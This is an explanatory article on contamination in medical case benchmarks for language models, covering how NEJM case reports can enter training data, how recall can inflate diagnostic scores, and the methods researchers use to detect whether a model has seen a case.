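# Contamination of case-based medical benchmarks and testing on cases published after the training cutoff

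## Medical case benchmarks, training cutoffs and contamination

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, can suggest diagnoses from a written description of a patient. Researchers often test this ability with case reports, which are published accounts of one patient's illness that usually end with the confirmed diagnosis. The best-known source is the Case Records of the Massachusetts General Hospital, a series in the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM). But the enormous amount of text that models are trained on may contain the same reports, including the diagnoses. A model trained on a case may be able to recall the diagnosis, and its score then overstates how well it can diagnose patients whose cases were not in its training data. Researchers call this problem contamination, and they usually respond by testing a model on cases published after its training data ends.

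Case 26-2022 in the NEJM series shows how hard it is to tell whether a model worked out a diagnosis or had seen the answer in training. The patient had Langerhans cell histiocytosis, a rare disease in which abnormal immune cells build up in the organs, here the lungs and liver. *Comparison of Frontier Open-Source and Proprietary Large Language Models for Complex Diagnoses* (Buckley, Crowe and colleagues, 2025) prints the answers that two models gave. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, suggested nine conditions, all of them wrong. Llama 3.1, a later model from Meta, listed ten, with the right one first. Llama 3.1 may be better at diagnosis, but the case may also have been in its training data. Its pretraining ran until December 2023, more than a year after the case appeared, while most of GPT-4's training data ends in September 2021, before the case appeared. Outsiders cannot tell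 from the answer which explanation is right, and they cannot check the training data because Meta has not published the details.

### The clinicopathological conference

The Case Records are clinicopathological conferences (CPCs), teaching sessions in which an expert reasons towards a diagnosis in front of colleagues, who then reveal what the patient had. Richard Cabot introduced them in 1923, and the journal has published them since. Buckley, Conci and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians*, collected 7,102 of them, dating from October 1923 to February 2025.

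A modern CPC opens with a section called "Presentation of Case", which gives the patient's history, the examination and the early test results. The expert's reasoning follows under the heading "Differential Diagnosis". A differential diagnosis is a ranked list of the diseases that could explain a patient's findings, and the expert explains why some belong near the top and others do not. The rest of the article covers the follow-up tests and ends with the final diagnosis, which a pathologist has usually confirmed.

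Computers have been tested on such cases for decades. *Reasoning foundations of medical diagnosis* (Ledley and Lusted, 1959), published in *Science*, applied symbolic logic and probability to the way physicians reason. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) credits that article with establishing difficult cases as the standard test for diagnostic programs. CPCs suit this purpose because they are hard, the answer rests on pathology rather than a grader's opinion, and an expert has already attempted each one from the same information. They have been used to test early programs that calculated probabilities, later ones that followed hand-written rules, and then symptom checkers that accept ordinary language. *Accuracy of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Model in a Complex Diagnostic Challenge* (Kanjee,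 Crowe and Rodman, 2023) cites a 2022 evaluation in which two such programs found the diagnosis in 58% to 68% of CPCs, though its graders marked answers only as useful or not useful.

Published medical cases were a fair test of a program built on hand-written rules, as long as its developers did not write rules to fit those cases, because the program contained only what they had put into it. Language models lack that protection because their developers do not choose each fact that goes in.

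Apart from contamination, CPCs are also limited as benchmarks because they favour rare diseases and odd presentations of common ones, and because editors have arranged the clues. McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues (2023) call them puzzles in *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models* and point out that no physician has such a complete and coherent account when a patient first walks in.

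### From case report to test item

Researchers turn a CPC into a test item by keeping only the text that comes before the discussion. The model or physician sees only this text, called the vignette. Kanjee and colleagues started with the 80 cases that NEJM published from January 2021 to December 2022. They dropped four that posed no diagnostic puzzle and six that were too long for a single chat with GPT-4. They pasted each of the other 70, up to the expert's first response, into a new chat with a standard prompt that explained the format and asked for a differential diagnosis ranked by probability. They had developed the prompt on seven cases from 2023, which they kept out of the test.

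Other groups cut the case text at different points. *Harnessing the open access version of ChatGPT for enhanced clinical opinions* kept everything before the "Differential Diagnosis" heading except the figures. McDuff and colleagues, at Google, extracted only the history of the present illness, a median of 1,031 words, and gave their model no images or tables of laboratory results. Two studies that report results on "the NEJM cases" may therefore have given their models rather different tasks.

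Graders then compare the model's list with the published diagnosis. This takes judgement, since a model may name a broader category of disease or one closely related to the right diagnosis. In the GPT-4 study, two physicians graded every list independently and a third settled disagreements. Larger studies use another language model as the grader. Buckley and colleagues, who had hundreds of CPCs to grade, used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 after finding that its grades matched physicians' grades on 86% of 1,467 lists.

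The most common summary of the results is top-k accuracy, the share of cases in which the correct diagnosis is among the first k on the list. Top-1 accuracy counts only cases where the model's first suggestion is right. Top-10 accuracy is far more lenient, so the choice of k can change how accurate a model appears. In *Evaluation of large language models as a diagnostic aid for complex medical cases*, researchers ran GPT-4 four times on each of 75 cases from the series. The correct diagnosis was in the top three in 42% of cases and somewhere on the list in 68%, but the lists averaged about 15 diagnoses.

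Many studies also report a Bond score, named after the lead author of a 2012 comparison of diagnostic programs. It grades the whole list by its closest entry. In the version that Kanjee and colleagues used, a list gets 5 if it includes the exact diagnosis, 4 for something very close, 3 for something closely related that might have helped, and 2 for something related but unlikely to help. A list with nothing close gets 0, and there is no grade of 1. One of their patients had an infection of the heart muscle with the bacterium *Listeria monocytogenes*. The graders gave a 4 to GPT-4's list, which didn't name *Listeria*. The list began with Lyme carditis, a different bacterial infection of the heart, followed by several other kinds of myocarditis.

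Position on the list does not affect the Bond score. In Case 4-2022, in which the patient had neurosyphilis, GPT-4 put syphilis tenth out of twelve and still earned a 5. The success rate also depends on which grades count as a success. GPT-4's lists for the 70 cases included the exact diagnosis 64% of the time, but Brodeur and colleagues calculated that the figure rises to 73% if a grade of 4 also counts. The scale varies too, since Bond's original ran in the opposite direction and the Google team's lowest grade is 1.

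### Training and the training cutoff

The longest stage of building a language model is pretraining, in which the model works through a vast amount of text and predicts each next word or word fragment from what came before. After each batch of predictions, software slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the correct continuation more likely. The model learns facts about diseases from whatever medical writing the text contains, which may include textbooks, patient leaflets and case reports.

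Later stages of training use smaller amounts of chosen material, such as example answers to imitate or tasks with a reward for success. For example, McDuff and colleagues further trained Google's general-purpose PaLM 2 on medical questions, medical conversations and summaries of health records.

The training cutoff is the date after which, according to the developer, a model's training data contains little or nothing. This date is not a strict boundary. Kanjee and colleagues could say only that most of GPT-4's data ended in September 2021. A stated date may also apply only to pretraining. OpenAI finished pretraining o1-preview in October 2023 but released it in September 2024, and the pretraining date does not show how recent the material used in later training stages was.

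A case is pre-cutoff for a model if it first became public before the model's training cutoff, and post-cutoff if it first became public afterwards. The label therefore depends on both the case and the model. For example, Case 26-2022 is post-cutoff for GPT-4 and pre-cutoff for Llama 3.1.

### Contamination, memorisation and knowledge

Contamination means that a model's training data contain the test case or other text that reveals the answer. That text can come from sources other than the journal. McDuff and colleagues excluded NEJM cases from their later training stage but acknowledged that the pretraining data might contain fragments of cases or entire ones, possibly from other websites that had reproduced them. Papers that test models on these cases can also reveal answers. Brodeur and colleagues' table of o1-preview's successes lists case numbers, including Case 26-2022, beside final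 diagnoses, and a later model may well train on that paper.

Memorisation means that a model has retained a particular case and can give the answer without working it out. Contamination makes this possible but does not guarantee it, since a model may see a text once among billions and retain nothing specific from it. Case 4-2022 appeared well over a year before Llama 3.1's pretraining ended, yet Llama 3.1 failed to suggest syphilis. Either the case was missing from Meta's data or the model had not retained it in a usable form.

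Neither word applies to ordinary medical knowledge. A model is supposed to have read about Langerhans cell histiocytosis, as a physician is, and the test is meant to measure whether it can use that reading to recognise the disease in a new patient. A physician who instead remembers that particular patient from an old issue of the journal has not made a diagnosis.

In principle, a developer could test whether a model's correct diagnosis depended on having seen the case by training a second model on the same text, minus that case and every retelling of it. The first model's success would have depended on seeing the case if the second model failed to name the disease, but not if the second model also named it. Training a large model is far too expensive to repeat for each case. Much of the appeal of cases published after the training cutoff is that the developer has, in effect, already left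 them out.

Medical knowledge is hard to separate from contamination when a disease is rare. If doctors have described only a few dozen patients with a condition, the reports on those patients contain most of what anyone can learn about it. A model trained on one of those reports has gained knowledge that is useful for the next patient, but it has also seen the answer to any test question based on that report.

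### GPT-4 on 70 cases

Work on language models and CPCs usually starts from the 2023 study by Kanjee and colleagues. GPT-4 listed the correct diagnosis in 45 of the 70 cases (64%) and ranked it first in 27 (39%). When Buckley and colleagues compared GPT-4 with Llama 3.1 on the same cases, they reported that GPT-4 ranked the correct diagnosis first in 26 and did not comment on the change. The one-case difference matters little, especially as the two original graders had agreed on the score for only 46 of the 70 lists.

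Kanjee and colleagues chose recent cases because of GPT-4's training cutoff, which makes their study an early, though partial, attempt at post-cutoff testing. The cases came from a two-year period starting in January 2021. The first nine months fall before the cutoff, and the study reported a single score for the whole period. Some of GPT-4's 45 successes could therefore in principle be recall, although most of the period came after the cutoff for most of the training data.

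Current models score far higher. Even o1-preview, which newer models have since replaced, listed the diagnosis in 78.3% of 143 cases (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026, *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*). But training cutoffs have also moved later, and all 70 cases that Kanjee and colleagues used were published before the cutoffs of o1-preview and Llama 3.1. When a newer model beats GPT-4 on these cases, better reasoning may explain the whole margin, or the newer model's training data may have included the answers, which were mostly published after GPT-4's cutoff.

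## How having seen a case changes a model's score

### Routes into the training data

A case published before a model's training cutoff could have been in its training data, but whether it was depends on how many copies of the report exist and where they are. Open-access archives are the most direct route into training data. PubMed Central, the free archive of the US National Library of Medicine, lets anyone download articles in bulk. *MedCaseReasoning* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found 98,994 free case reports there from January 2005 to April 2025. Some developers of medical models train on this archive deliberately. Meditron, for example, is a version of Meta's Llama 2 with extra pretraining on PubMed Central articles, other medical abstracts and clinical guidelines.

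The NEJM Case Records require a subscription, but paywalled text can still end up in training data. *Building Models of Neurological Language* (2025) describes a small academic project that gathered case reports through University College London's library, from journals including *BMJ Case Reports*, and used them as pretraining data. Commercial developers rarely disclose their sources, so outsiders do not know how often they do the same.

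Titles and abstracts are usually free to read even when the article is not, and they often contain the answer. *The CARE guidelines checklist*, a standard for writing case reports, lists the diagnosis as one example of the "phenomenon of greatest interest" that should appear in the title. By contrast, the titles of NEJM's Case Records typically give only the patient's age, sex and main complaint.

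Summaries can also contain the answer. The neurology project created a second dataset by condensing each case report into a short sentence that includes the diagnosis, much as teaching websites do for students. *Jev in Medicine* (2026), which tested two models on 33 NEJM cases among other material, acknowledges that the final diagnoses are available online. Other datasets reuse the cases under a new name. *DC3* (2019) compiled 31 difficult cases from Massachusetts General Hospital, with their diagnoses in a standard medical code, and the later benchmark DiagnosisArena includes NEJM case reports.

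Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, can expose a model to cases in a more concentrated form than pretraining does. MedCaseReasoning used language models to divide each suitable report into a vignette, the clinicians' reasoning and the final diagnosis. Several rounds of filtering left 13,092 cases for training and 897 for testing. Fine-tuning of this kind trains the model to produce the diagnosis from the vignette, which is the same task as in a benchmark, whereas in pretraining the diagnosis is a few words in a long article.

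Fine-tuning can also expose a model to cases published after its stated training cutoff. *Quantifying the Reasoning Abilities of LLMs on Real-world Clinical Cases* (2025) introduced MedR-Bench, a benchmark of 1,453 PubMed Central cases published after July 2024, a date chosen with models' cutoffs in mind. The MedCaseReasoning collection comes from the same archive and runs to April 2025. Llama 3.1's pretraining data ends in December 2023, so every MedR-Bench case was published after its cutoff. But a version of Llama 3.1 fine-tuned on MedCaseReasoning may have trained on some of those cases and their answers.

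The fine-tuned models also improved on 302 NEJM cases that were not in the fine-tuning data. Besides the answers to the cases they were trained on, they must have learned something that helped with other patients' cases.

### Verbatim recall, gist and learned associations

GPT-4 missed the diagnosis in the patient with a *Listeria* infection of the heart muscle. Suppose a later model is trained on the published report and gets the case right. The correct answer alone wouldn't show what the model had retained. It may be able to reproduce the report word for word, or it may remember only that a patient with roughly this history had *Listeria*. It may also retain nothing about this patient but have learned to link an unusual cluster of findings with *Listeria*.

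Verbatim recall is the easiest to measure, and it seems to be rare for journal articles. Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, gave models the first 50 tokens (words or word fragments) of a document and checked whether the continuation matched the original for 30 tokens in a row. The smaller version of Meditron produced a match for 10.48% of clinical guidelines but only 0.25% of full-text articles from PubMed Central. Llama 2, which lacks the extra medical training, produced a match for 0.18% of the articles. The guideline figure overstates what Meditron had learned about medicine, because many of the matching passages were copies of the same website disclaimer.

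A model may have memorized an answer even when it cannot reproduce the text around it. The same researchers tested a medical version of Llama 3 that had been fine-tuned on MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. It matched 30 tokens in a row in only 0.19% of tests, but when an answer option was removed, it reproduced that option exactly in 18.1% of tests. The original LLaMA, whose fine-tuning data did not include these questions, reproduced 6%, so some options are easy to guess. Llama 3 itself reproduced 14.2%, but Meta has not published its fine-tuning data, so it is unclear how much of that is guesswork.

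Recall of a case's gist is harder to detect than verbatim recall. *EarlyDx* (2026), a benchmark based on hospital records, acknowledges that no external test can rule out training data that influenced a model's behaviour but that the model does not repeat.

A learned link between findings and a diagnosis is the closest thing to ordinary medical knowledge that a model can retain from a case. The link will help the model with other patients if the findings do point to *Listeria*, but it will mislead the model if it is based on a coincidence, such as the patient's job or a recent trip. Testing the model on the original case cannot distinguish the two kinds of link, because either produces the right answer.

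How much a model retains depends partly on repetition. *Merlin* (2026) summarises earlier work in which memorisation rose with the logarithm of the number of copies, and near-copies counted about 0.8 times as much as exact ones. Reprints and close paraphrases of a famous case therefore increase how much of it a model memorises.

The evidence is mixed on whether seeing a test item only a few times raises a model's score. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) found that a small model almost completely forgot minor benchmark contamination by the end of pretraining. *Hubble* (2025) trained models in pairs, one on ordinary text and the other on the same text with test items inserted up to 256 times, and found that a single copy could be enough to raise accuracy on an item. Results from small models may understate the problem for commercial ones, since larger models memorise more and need fewer repetitions,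 according to research reviewed in *FictionalQA* (2025).

### How much recall adds to a score

A simple formula shows how these factors combine. Let *a* be the model's accuracy without recall, *s* the share of test cases that were in its training data, and *r* the chance that recall rescues a case the model would otherwise miss. Then

observed accuracy = *a* + *s*·*r*·(1 − *a*)

Suppose that *a* is 0.60, *s* is 0.5 and *r* is 0.4. Out of 100 cases, the model would solve 60 without recall and miss the other 40. It has seen 20 of those 40, and it gets 8 of those 20 right through recall. Its observed accuracy is therefore 0.68.

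*s* and *r* are separate in the formula because a model can store a test item without using it to answer. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) describes earlier experiments that made this distinction, in which larger models and more repetitions both increased the use of stored items.

Outsiders usually know neither value for a commercial model, so they cannot calculate its true accuracy from its score. An observed accuracy of 0.68 means a true accuracy of 0.60 if *r* is 0.4, but only about 0.47 if *r* is 0.8. Researchers who control the training data can measure true accuracy. *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (2026) used the Hubble pairs to simulate tests of 500 items in which 30% were contaminated, and took the true accuracy, *a*, from the model that had not trained on the inserted items.

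Contamination can also reverse a ranking. In this example, Model C is the best at diagnosis but finishes last:

| Model | Accuracy without recall (*a*) | Share of cases seen (*s*) | Chance of rescue (*r*) | Observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.680 |
| B | 0.58 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.664 |
| C | 0.62 | 0 | – | 0.620 |

Models A and B stay in the right order because they have the same *s* and *r*, but the difference between them shrinks from 2 percentage points to 1.6.

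Something similar has happened outside medicine. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) ranked models on 208 forecasting questions, some of which had been settled before the models' training cutoffs, and then on 94 questions that were all settled after the cutoffs. Claude Opus fell from second place to ninth, while the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B rose from fourteenth to sixth. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.53. Contamination may not explain all of the change, because the second set was smaller and about half of its questions were new.

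The formula also gives the accuracy gap between seen and unseen cases, which is *r*·(1 − *a*). With *r* at 0.4, the gap is 16 points for a model with a true accuracy of 0.60 but only 4 points for one at 0.90, because the better model makes fewer mistakes that recall could fix. A small gap in a strong model is therefore weak evidence that the model has memorized little. In practice, the gap may not shrink as models grow, because *r* may rise too. If *a* rises from 0.60 to 0.80 while *r* rises from 0.4 to 0.8, the gap stays at 16 points.

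An evaluator who knows only publication dates will see a smaller gap, because some older cases never reached the training data. If the model saw half of the pre-cutoff cases, the gap between pre-cutoff and post-cutoff scores in the first example is 8 points instead of 16.

The choice of metric matters for the same reason. Suppose GPT-4's scores of 39% for first-ranked diagnoses and 64% for the whole list were its true accuracies. If the model had seen half the cases and *r* were 0.4 for both measures, recall would add about 12 percentage points to the first-ranked score and 7 to the whole-list score.

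The formula assumes that recall can only help, but a model may remember a similar case with a different diagnosis and give that answer instead. The Hubble models made this kind of error on general language tests, where they did worse on items that closely resembled ones they had trained on than on entirely new items. Suppose such mix-ups make a model miss 5% of the unseen cases it would otherwise solve. In the first example, accuracy on unseen cases drops from 0.60 to 0.57, and the gap widens from 16 points to 19 even though recall helps the model solve no more cases than before.

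The formula also treats all cases alike, but a model is more likely to remember a famous case because more copies of it are online. If famous cases tend to have textbook features, the model would have solved many of them anyway, so recall adds less to the score than the formula predicts. Recall adds more than predicted if the cases are famous because they were hard to diagnose.

### The NOHARM experiment

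In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2026) deliberately contaminated two systems to see what the results would look like. Their benchmark, NOHARM, tests advice on managing patients as well as diagnosis. It consists of 100 cases based on questions that primary care physicians sent to specialists at Stanford, plus ten altered versions of each. A model's score depends on whether it recommends the actions a panel of physicians rated appropriate and avoids the harmful ones. In June 2026 the team released 30% of the benchmark with its answers and kept the rest private.

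The first contaminated system was Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, with no extra training. The team put the released cases and the experts' recommendations into its prompt, told it to use them where they applied, and asked it about every case. The second was MedGemma 1.5 4B, a small medical model also from Google, which the team fine-tuned on 330 examples for four passes. Neither system had access to the private cases.

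Both were nearly perfect on the released cases and clearly worse on the private ones. The paper shows the scores only on a chart without numbers, so the exact size of the drop isn't given. In the formula, the experiment raised *s* to 1 and *r* close to 1 on the released cases, so a system would score almost 100% on them however poor its own judgement is.

None of the models in the main evaluation showed this pattern, and scores on the two parts of the benchmark had a correlation of 0.95 across models. The team concluded that overfitting to the released cases is easy to detect. That is convincing for contamination as heavy as theirs, but a model that came across a few of the cases during pretraining would be much harder to spot. With *a* at 0.60 and *r* at 0.1, even a model that had seen every released case would gain only 4 points on them, and the released part probably contains just 30 distinct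 cases with their variants. The high correlation does not rule out such a gain, because it would be the same if every model gained 4 points on the released cases. Any model that the team tested before the June release could not have trained on the released answers.

The Gemini half of the experiment also shows that a system can exploit known answers without any change to the model. A chatbot with web search could do the same by finding the case report during the test, even if the case was published after the model's training cutoff.

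### Physician comparisons, test ordering and misleading advice

Recall can make a model outscore physicians when it would otherwise score below them. Suppose that physicians solve 64% of a set of cases and a model would solve 60% without recall. With the values from the first example, the model scores 68% and appears to beat them by 4 points. Physicians may remember cases too, especially from a journal as widely read as NEJM. *Jev in Medicine* compared its models with NEJM readers who had answered online polls, but those readers chose to take part, and nobody knows their expertise or what they had already read.

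Having seen a case can also make a model look more economical on benchmarks that reveal the case in stages. In SDBench, which is made from NEJM cases, a model has to request each test, and the benchmark adds up the cost. A model that recognises the case from the opening lines can go straight to the test that confirms the diagnosis. Its total will be lower than that of a physician who does not know the answer and has to order tests to rule out other diseases.

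A model that has seen a case before may also recognize it from the opening and appear to have diagnosed it early. In *CUPCase*, Perets, Ben Shoham and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o on open-access case reports. When it saw only the first fifth of the text, it kept 87% of its multiple-choice performance and 88% of its free-text performance. They took this as a sign that models could help with early diagnosis. Recall could produce the same result, but there are more ordinary explanations. The opening of a report may contain the most telling symptoms, and answer options help a model that has little other information. The free-text score measured similarity of wording and meaning, so a wrong diagnosis could still score fairly high.

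Some results suggest that recall is not the main influence on scores in these tests. In *Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), models had to question a simulated patient and order investigations, again in cases drawn from published reports. They often failed to order helpful investigations and asked for obscure ones, such as genetic tests. A model that remembered the diagnosis should have chosen more relevant investigations.

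Recall can also make a model seem hard to mislead, because a model that has memorized the diagnosis may be more likely to stick to it. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) added misleading notes from a clinician to 61 NEJM cases, and models listed the right diagnosis 5.4 percentage points less often on average. If the models had memorized some of those cases, similar notes could reduce accuracy more for a new patient.

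## Ways to detect whether a model has seen a case

The most direct way to find out whether a model has seen a case is to search its training data, but usually only the developer can do that. Outsiders can give the model the opening of a case report and check whether it continues in the original words. If the developer discloses the probability that the model assigns to each word, outsiders can also check whether the probabilities for the report are unusually high, which may indicate that it was in the training data.

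### Searching the training data

McDuff and colleagues could search the pretraining data because they work at Google, which trained the underlying model, PaLM 2. They checked 302 NEJM cases and counted a case as overlapping if any 512 consecutive characters of its text appeared in even one document in the data. A typical vignette in their set has about 6,600 characters, and 512 characters is about 80 words.

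The search found matches for 51 of the 302 cases (16.9%), and none of the 51 dated from 2022 or later. That is roughly one in five of the older cases. The team then compared accuracy on the whole set with accuracy on the cases from 2022 and 2023. The physicians in this table worked without a search engine or a model:

| Cases | Model, top-1 | Model, top-10 | Physicians, top-1 | Physicians, top-10 |
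|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 302 | 29.2% | 59.1% | 15.9% | 33.6% |
| 2022 and 2023 only, no overlap | 35.4% | 55.4% | 13.8% | 34.6% |

The original table lists 56 cases in the second group, but the percentages fit the 65 recent cases mentioned in the text. For example, 23 correct answers out of 65 is 35.4%, and no whole number out of 56 gives that figure.

McDuff and colleagues saw no substantial difference between older and newer cases. The model's top-10 accuracy was 3.7 percentage points lower on the recent cases, as would be expected if it recalled the older ones. But its top-1 accuracy was 6.2 points higher, and recall should have raised top-1 accuracy on the older cases at least as much as top-10 accuracy. The physicians' scores were nearly the same on both sets, so a change in difficulty probably does not explain the pattern. The differences in the table are slightly too small because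 the 302 cases include the recent ones. On the older cases alone, the model's calculated top-1 and top-10 accuracies are about 27.5% and 60%.

This comparison divides the cases by date rather than by overlap. If 51 cases had a match, 251 did not, and most of those 251 appeared before 2022. When McDuff and colleagues published the study in *Nature* in 2025, they added a row for 249 cases with "partial overlap", on which the model scored 29.9% for top-1 accuracy and 61.4% for top-10. Those percentages fit a total of 251 cases but not 249, so the row may describe the cases without a match. In that case, the model's accuracy on the 51 matching cases was about 26% for top-1 and 48% for top-10. This is lower than on the other cases, whereas recall would have made it higher, although chance could account for much of the difference in a group of 51.

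The main weakness of the search is that it finds only exact copies. It misses paraphrases, as well as any copy that differs from the original by one character in every stretch of 512. For example, a teaching website could retell Case 4-2022, the patient with neurosyphilis, in two paragraphs and give the diagnosis without sharing 80 consecutive words with the journal. A table of case numbers and final diagnoses, like the one that Brodeur and colleagues printed, would give the answer in a single line. A shorter window would catch more retellings, but it would also match stock phrases that appear in thousands of medical documents.

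A match can also be harmless, for example when the matching passage comes from the patient's history and the document stops before the diagnosis.

### Asking the model to continue the text

An evaluator can run a completion probe on any model that accepts prompts. The evaluator splits a text in two, gives the model the first part and compares the model's continuation with the real second part. A long, almost identical continuation is strong evidence of memorisation, because a model is very unlikely to produce one by chance.

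Nori, King and colleagues (2023), in *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems*, ran an early memorization test on exam questions. They gave GPT-4 the first half of each question and counted a near-exact match if its completion differed from the original second half in fewer than 5% of characters. GPT-4 reproduced questions from SQuAD 2.0, a public reading-comprehension test, with 99% overlap 17% of the time. On two sets of official practice questions for the US medical licensing exam, it never reached 50% overlap. The team described the test as having "high precision but unknown recall", meaning that a match probably shows the question was in the training data, but nobody knows how many questions in the training data the test misses.

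Sarma, Hanss and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to patient cases in *Simulated Reasoning and Self-Verification for Psychiatric Diagnosis in Generalist Large Language Models*. They took 106 vignettes from a casebook that accompanies DSM-5-TR, the standard American manual of psychiatric diagnoses, and cut each one at two points, after the third sentence and halfway through. They asked two OpenAI models and two Google models for the next two or three sentences exactly as they appear in the source, or for a plausible continuation if the model did not recognise the text.

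No model reproduced a single sentence exactly. Sarma and colleagues also used two similarity measures that run from 0 to 1. ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, averaged between 0.106 and 0.154 for the four models. BLEU-4, which is based on shared runs of up to four words, averaged 0.013 or less. They found these results reassuring but accepted that the vignettes might still have been in the training data and might have raised the models' scores.

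A ROUGE-L score of 0.15 is hard to interpret without knowing what a model would score on text it has never seen. Baumgärtel, Bono and colleagues (2026) measured this in *A systematic evaluation and benchmarking of text summarization methods for biomedical literature*. They gave eight models the first sentence of an abstract from their benchmark of 1,000 biomedical abstracts and asked for the rest. Depending on the model, 24% to 40% of the abstracts predated the training cutoff. ROUGE-L averaged about 0.135 both for abstracts from before the cutoff and for those from after it, and none of the models did significantly better on the older ones.

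A model therefore scores about 13.5% by writing a plausible abstract. The psychiatric scores, equivalent to 11% to 15%, are in the same range, although abstracts and vignettes are different kinds of text. Baumgärtel and colleagues' result supports their conclusion that the models were not reproducing memorised content, but it does not show that the older abstracts were missing from the training data.

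Experiments on models with known training data show that these probes can miss most of it. Meditron is a version of Llama 2 with extra training on medical text, including abstracts from MEDLINE, a database of medical articles. When Li and colleagues tested the larger Meditron model on these abstracts, it reproduced 30 tokens in a row in only 0.59% of tests. The smaller model did so in 0.50%, no more often than Llama 2 without the extra training. Li and colleagues suspect that Llama 2 had also trained on these abstracts, which would mean that the probe missed nearly all of them in both models.

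The length of the prompt also affects how much memorisation a test detects. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a version of Llama 3 on 10,000 hospital records and then asked it to continue them. It matched 30 tokens in a row in 2.29% of tests when the prompt contained 50 tokens, and in 28.17% when the prompt contained 500. But the same model without this fine-tuning also did so in 7.24% of tests with the longer prompt, perhaps because hospital notes repeat standard phrases and earlier entries. An evaluator would therefore have needed long prompts to detect most of the memorisation, and a baseline to avoid overestimating it.

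Developers may have trained commercial chatbots not to reproduce long passages of copyrighted text. A chatbot with that training could fail a completion probe on an NEJM case and still give the diagnosis from memory.

### Membership inference

Membership inference is a way to guess whether a text was in a model's training data. The evaluator runs the text through the model and records the probability it assigned to each token, given the tokens before it. Training raises these probabilities for texts in the training data, so unusually high values suggest that the text was included. Outsiders can calculate these probabilities for models they can run themselves, but developers of commercial models often do not disclose them.

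High probabilities alone prove little, because any model will find a formulaic text easy to predict. Xu, Wu and Ryu (2026), in *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision–Language Benchmarks*, used a score called Min-K%++, which tries to correct for this. Each token gets the value

*z* = (log *p* − *μ*) / *σ*

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the actual token, and *μ* and *σ* are the mean and spread of the log-probabilities in the model's prediction at that point. The score for the whole text is the average of the lowest *K*% of these values, with *K* set to 20 in this study. A higher score makes it more likely that the text was in the training data.

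The score uses the lowest values because having seen a text should help a model most with the words that are hardest to predict. In the report of the patient with a *Listeria* infection of the heart muscle, most models could predict "blood pressure" after a list of vital signs. The first mention of *Listeria* would be much harder to predict for a model that had not been trained on the report than for one that had.

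Differences in date can make these methods look more reliable than they are. To check whether a score works, researchers need some texts that were in the training data and some that were not, and they have often used dates to tell them apart. WikiMIA, for example, treats Wikipedia pages from before 2017 as seen and pages from after 2023 as unseen. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) points out that vocabulary, topics and style also change over time, so a score may appear to detect training data when it is only distinguishing old text from new. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) argues that someone could separate the two groups without using the model, just by working out whether each text was written before or after 2023.

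*LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) tested membership scores on Pythia, a family of models with public training data. It compared two sets of Wikipedia articles that the models had not trained on, one held out from the same collection as the training data and the other from after 2023. A correct test would have found no difference in membership, but the scores separated the two sets. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) found that such methods did much better when the unseen texts were newer than the seen ones than when both came from the same period.

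With case reports, this could lead an evaluator to conclude that a model has seen cases it has not. An old NEJM case that was only ever available behind the paywall would still mention the drugs, tests and diseases that fill other medical writing from the same years. Its wording would resemble text the model was trained on, so the score could flag it as seen.

One remedy is to compare texts from just before and just after the training cutoff, when language has had little time to change. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) discusses a study that did this for the model OpenLLaMA, using research papers from one month before and one month after its cutoff. Simple classifiers could not distinguish the two groups. But texts from just after a cutoff are also the most likely to be in the training data by mistake, and OpenAI has acknowledged that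 its models' data may include material from after the official date. The remedy is also impractical for NEJM cases. McDuff and colleagues' collection has 39 cases from 2022, so a window of one month before and after the cutoff would contain about three cases on each side.

### An audit of medical image benchmarks

Xu, Wu and Ryu tested several detection methods on four open models that answer questions about medical images. They audited the models on three public question sets (SLAKE, PathVQA and VQA-RAD) and extended part of the audit to a fourth, OmniMedVQA. As a control they used BLIP-2, a general-purpose model from 2023 with no documented training on medical question sets. If a method also flags BLIP-2 as contaminated, it is probably detecting something other than contamination.

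Two methods failed this check. The first compared a model's Min-K%++ score on each question with the median score of the other models. On SLAKE, it flagged about 24% of questions for both CheXagent, a chest X-ray model, and LLaVA-OneVision, a general model. When Xu and colleagues added BLIP-2 to the group, the method flagged about 20% of questions for each of the three. The second method compared the 25 questions that were easiest for each model. CheXagent and LLaVA-OneVision had identical lists for SLAKE, but BLIP-2 had the same list, so the match no longer suggested shared training data.

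This happened because many SLAKE questions have very short answers, such as "yes" or the name of an organ, and some models give such answers high probabilities whether or not they have seen the question. The other two models in the audit scored low across all of SLAKE, which lowered the median and made any score above it look suspicious.

A test based on question order was more reliable. A model trained on a benchmark file may assign a higher probability to the questions in their published order than in a random one. Xu and colleagues compared the published order with 10,000 random shuffles. OmniMedVQA's published order was unusually predictable for all five medical and general models tested, but not for BLIP-2. The researchers advise treating the public copy of OmniMedVQA as contaminated. SLAKE's published order was also unusually predictable for one model, Qwen2.5-VL, but not for the controls.

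On PathVQA, however, the order test flagged both LLaVA-OneVision and BLIP-2, probably because the file groups questions about the same source slide. That grouping could make the published order easier to predict even for a model that had never seen the file. The order test is also of limited use for case reports. It could detect training on a packaged dataset such as MedCaseReasoning, but the NEJM cases are separate articles, so a model trained on them individually would have no file order to memorize.

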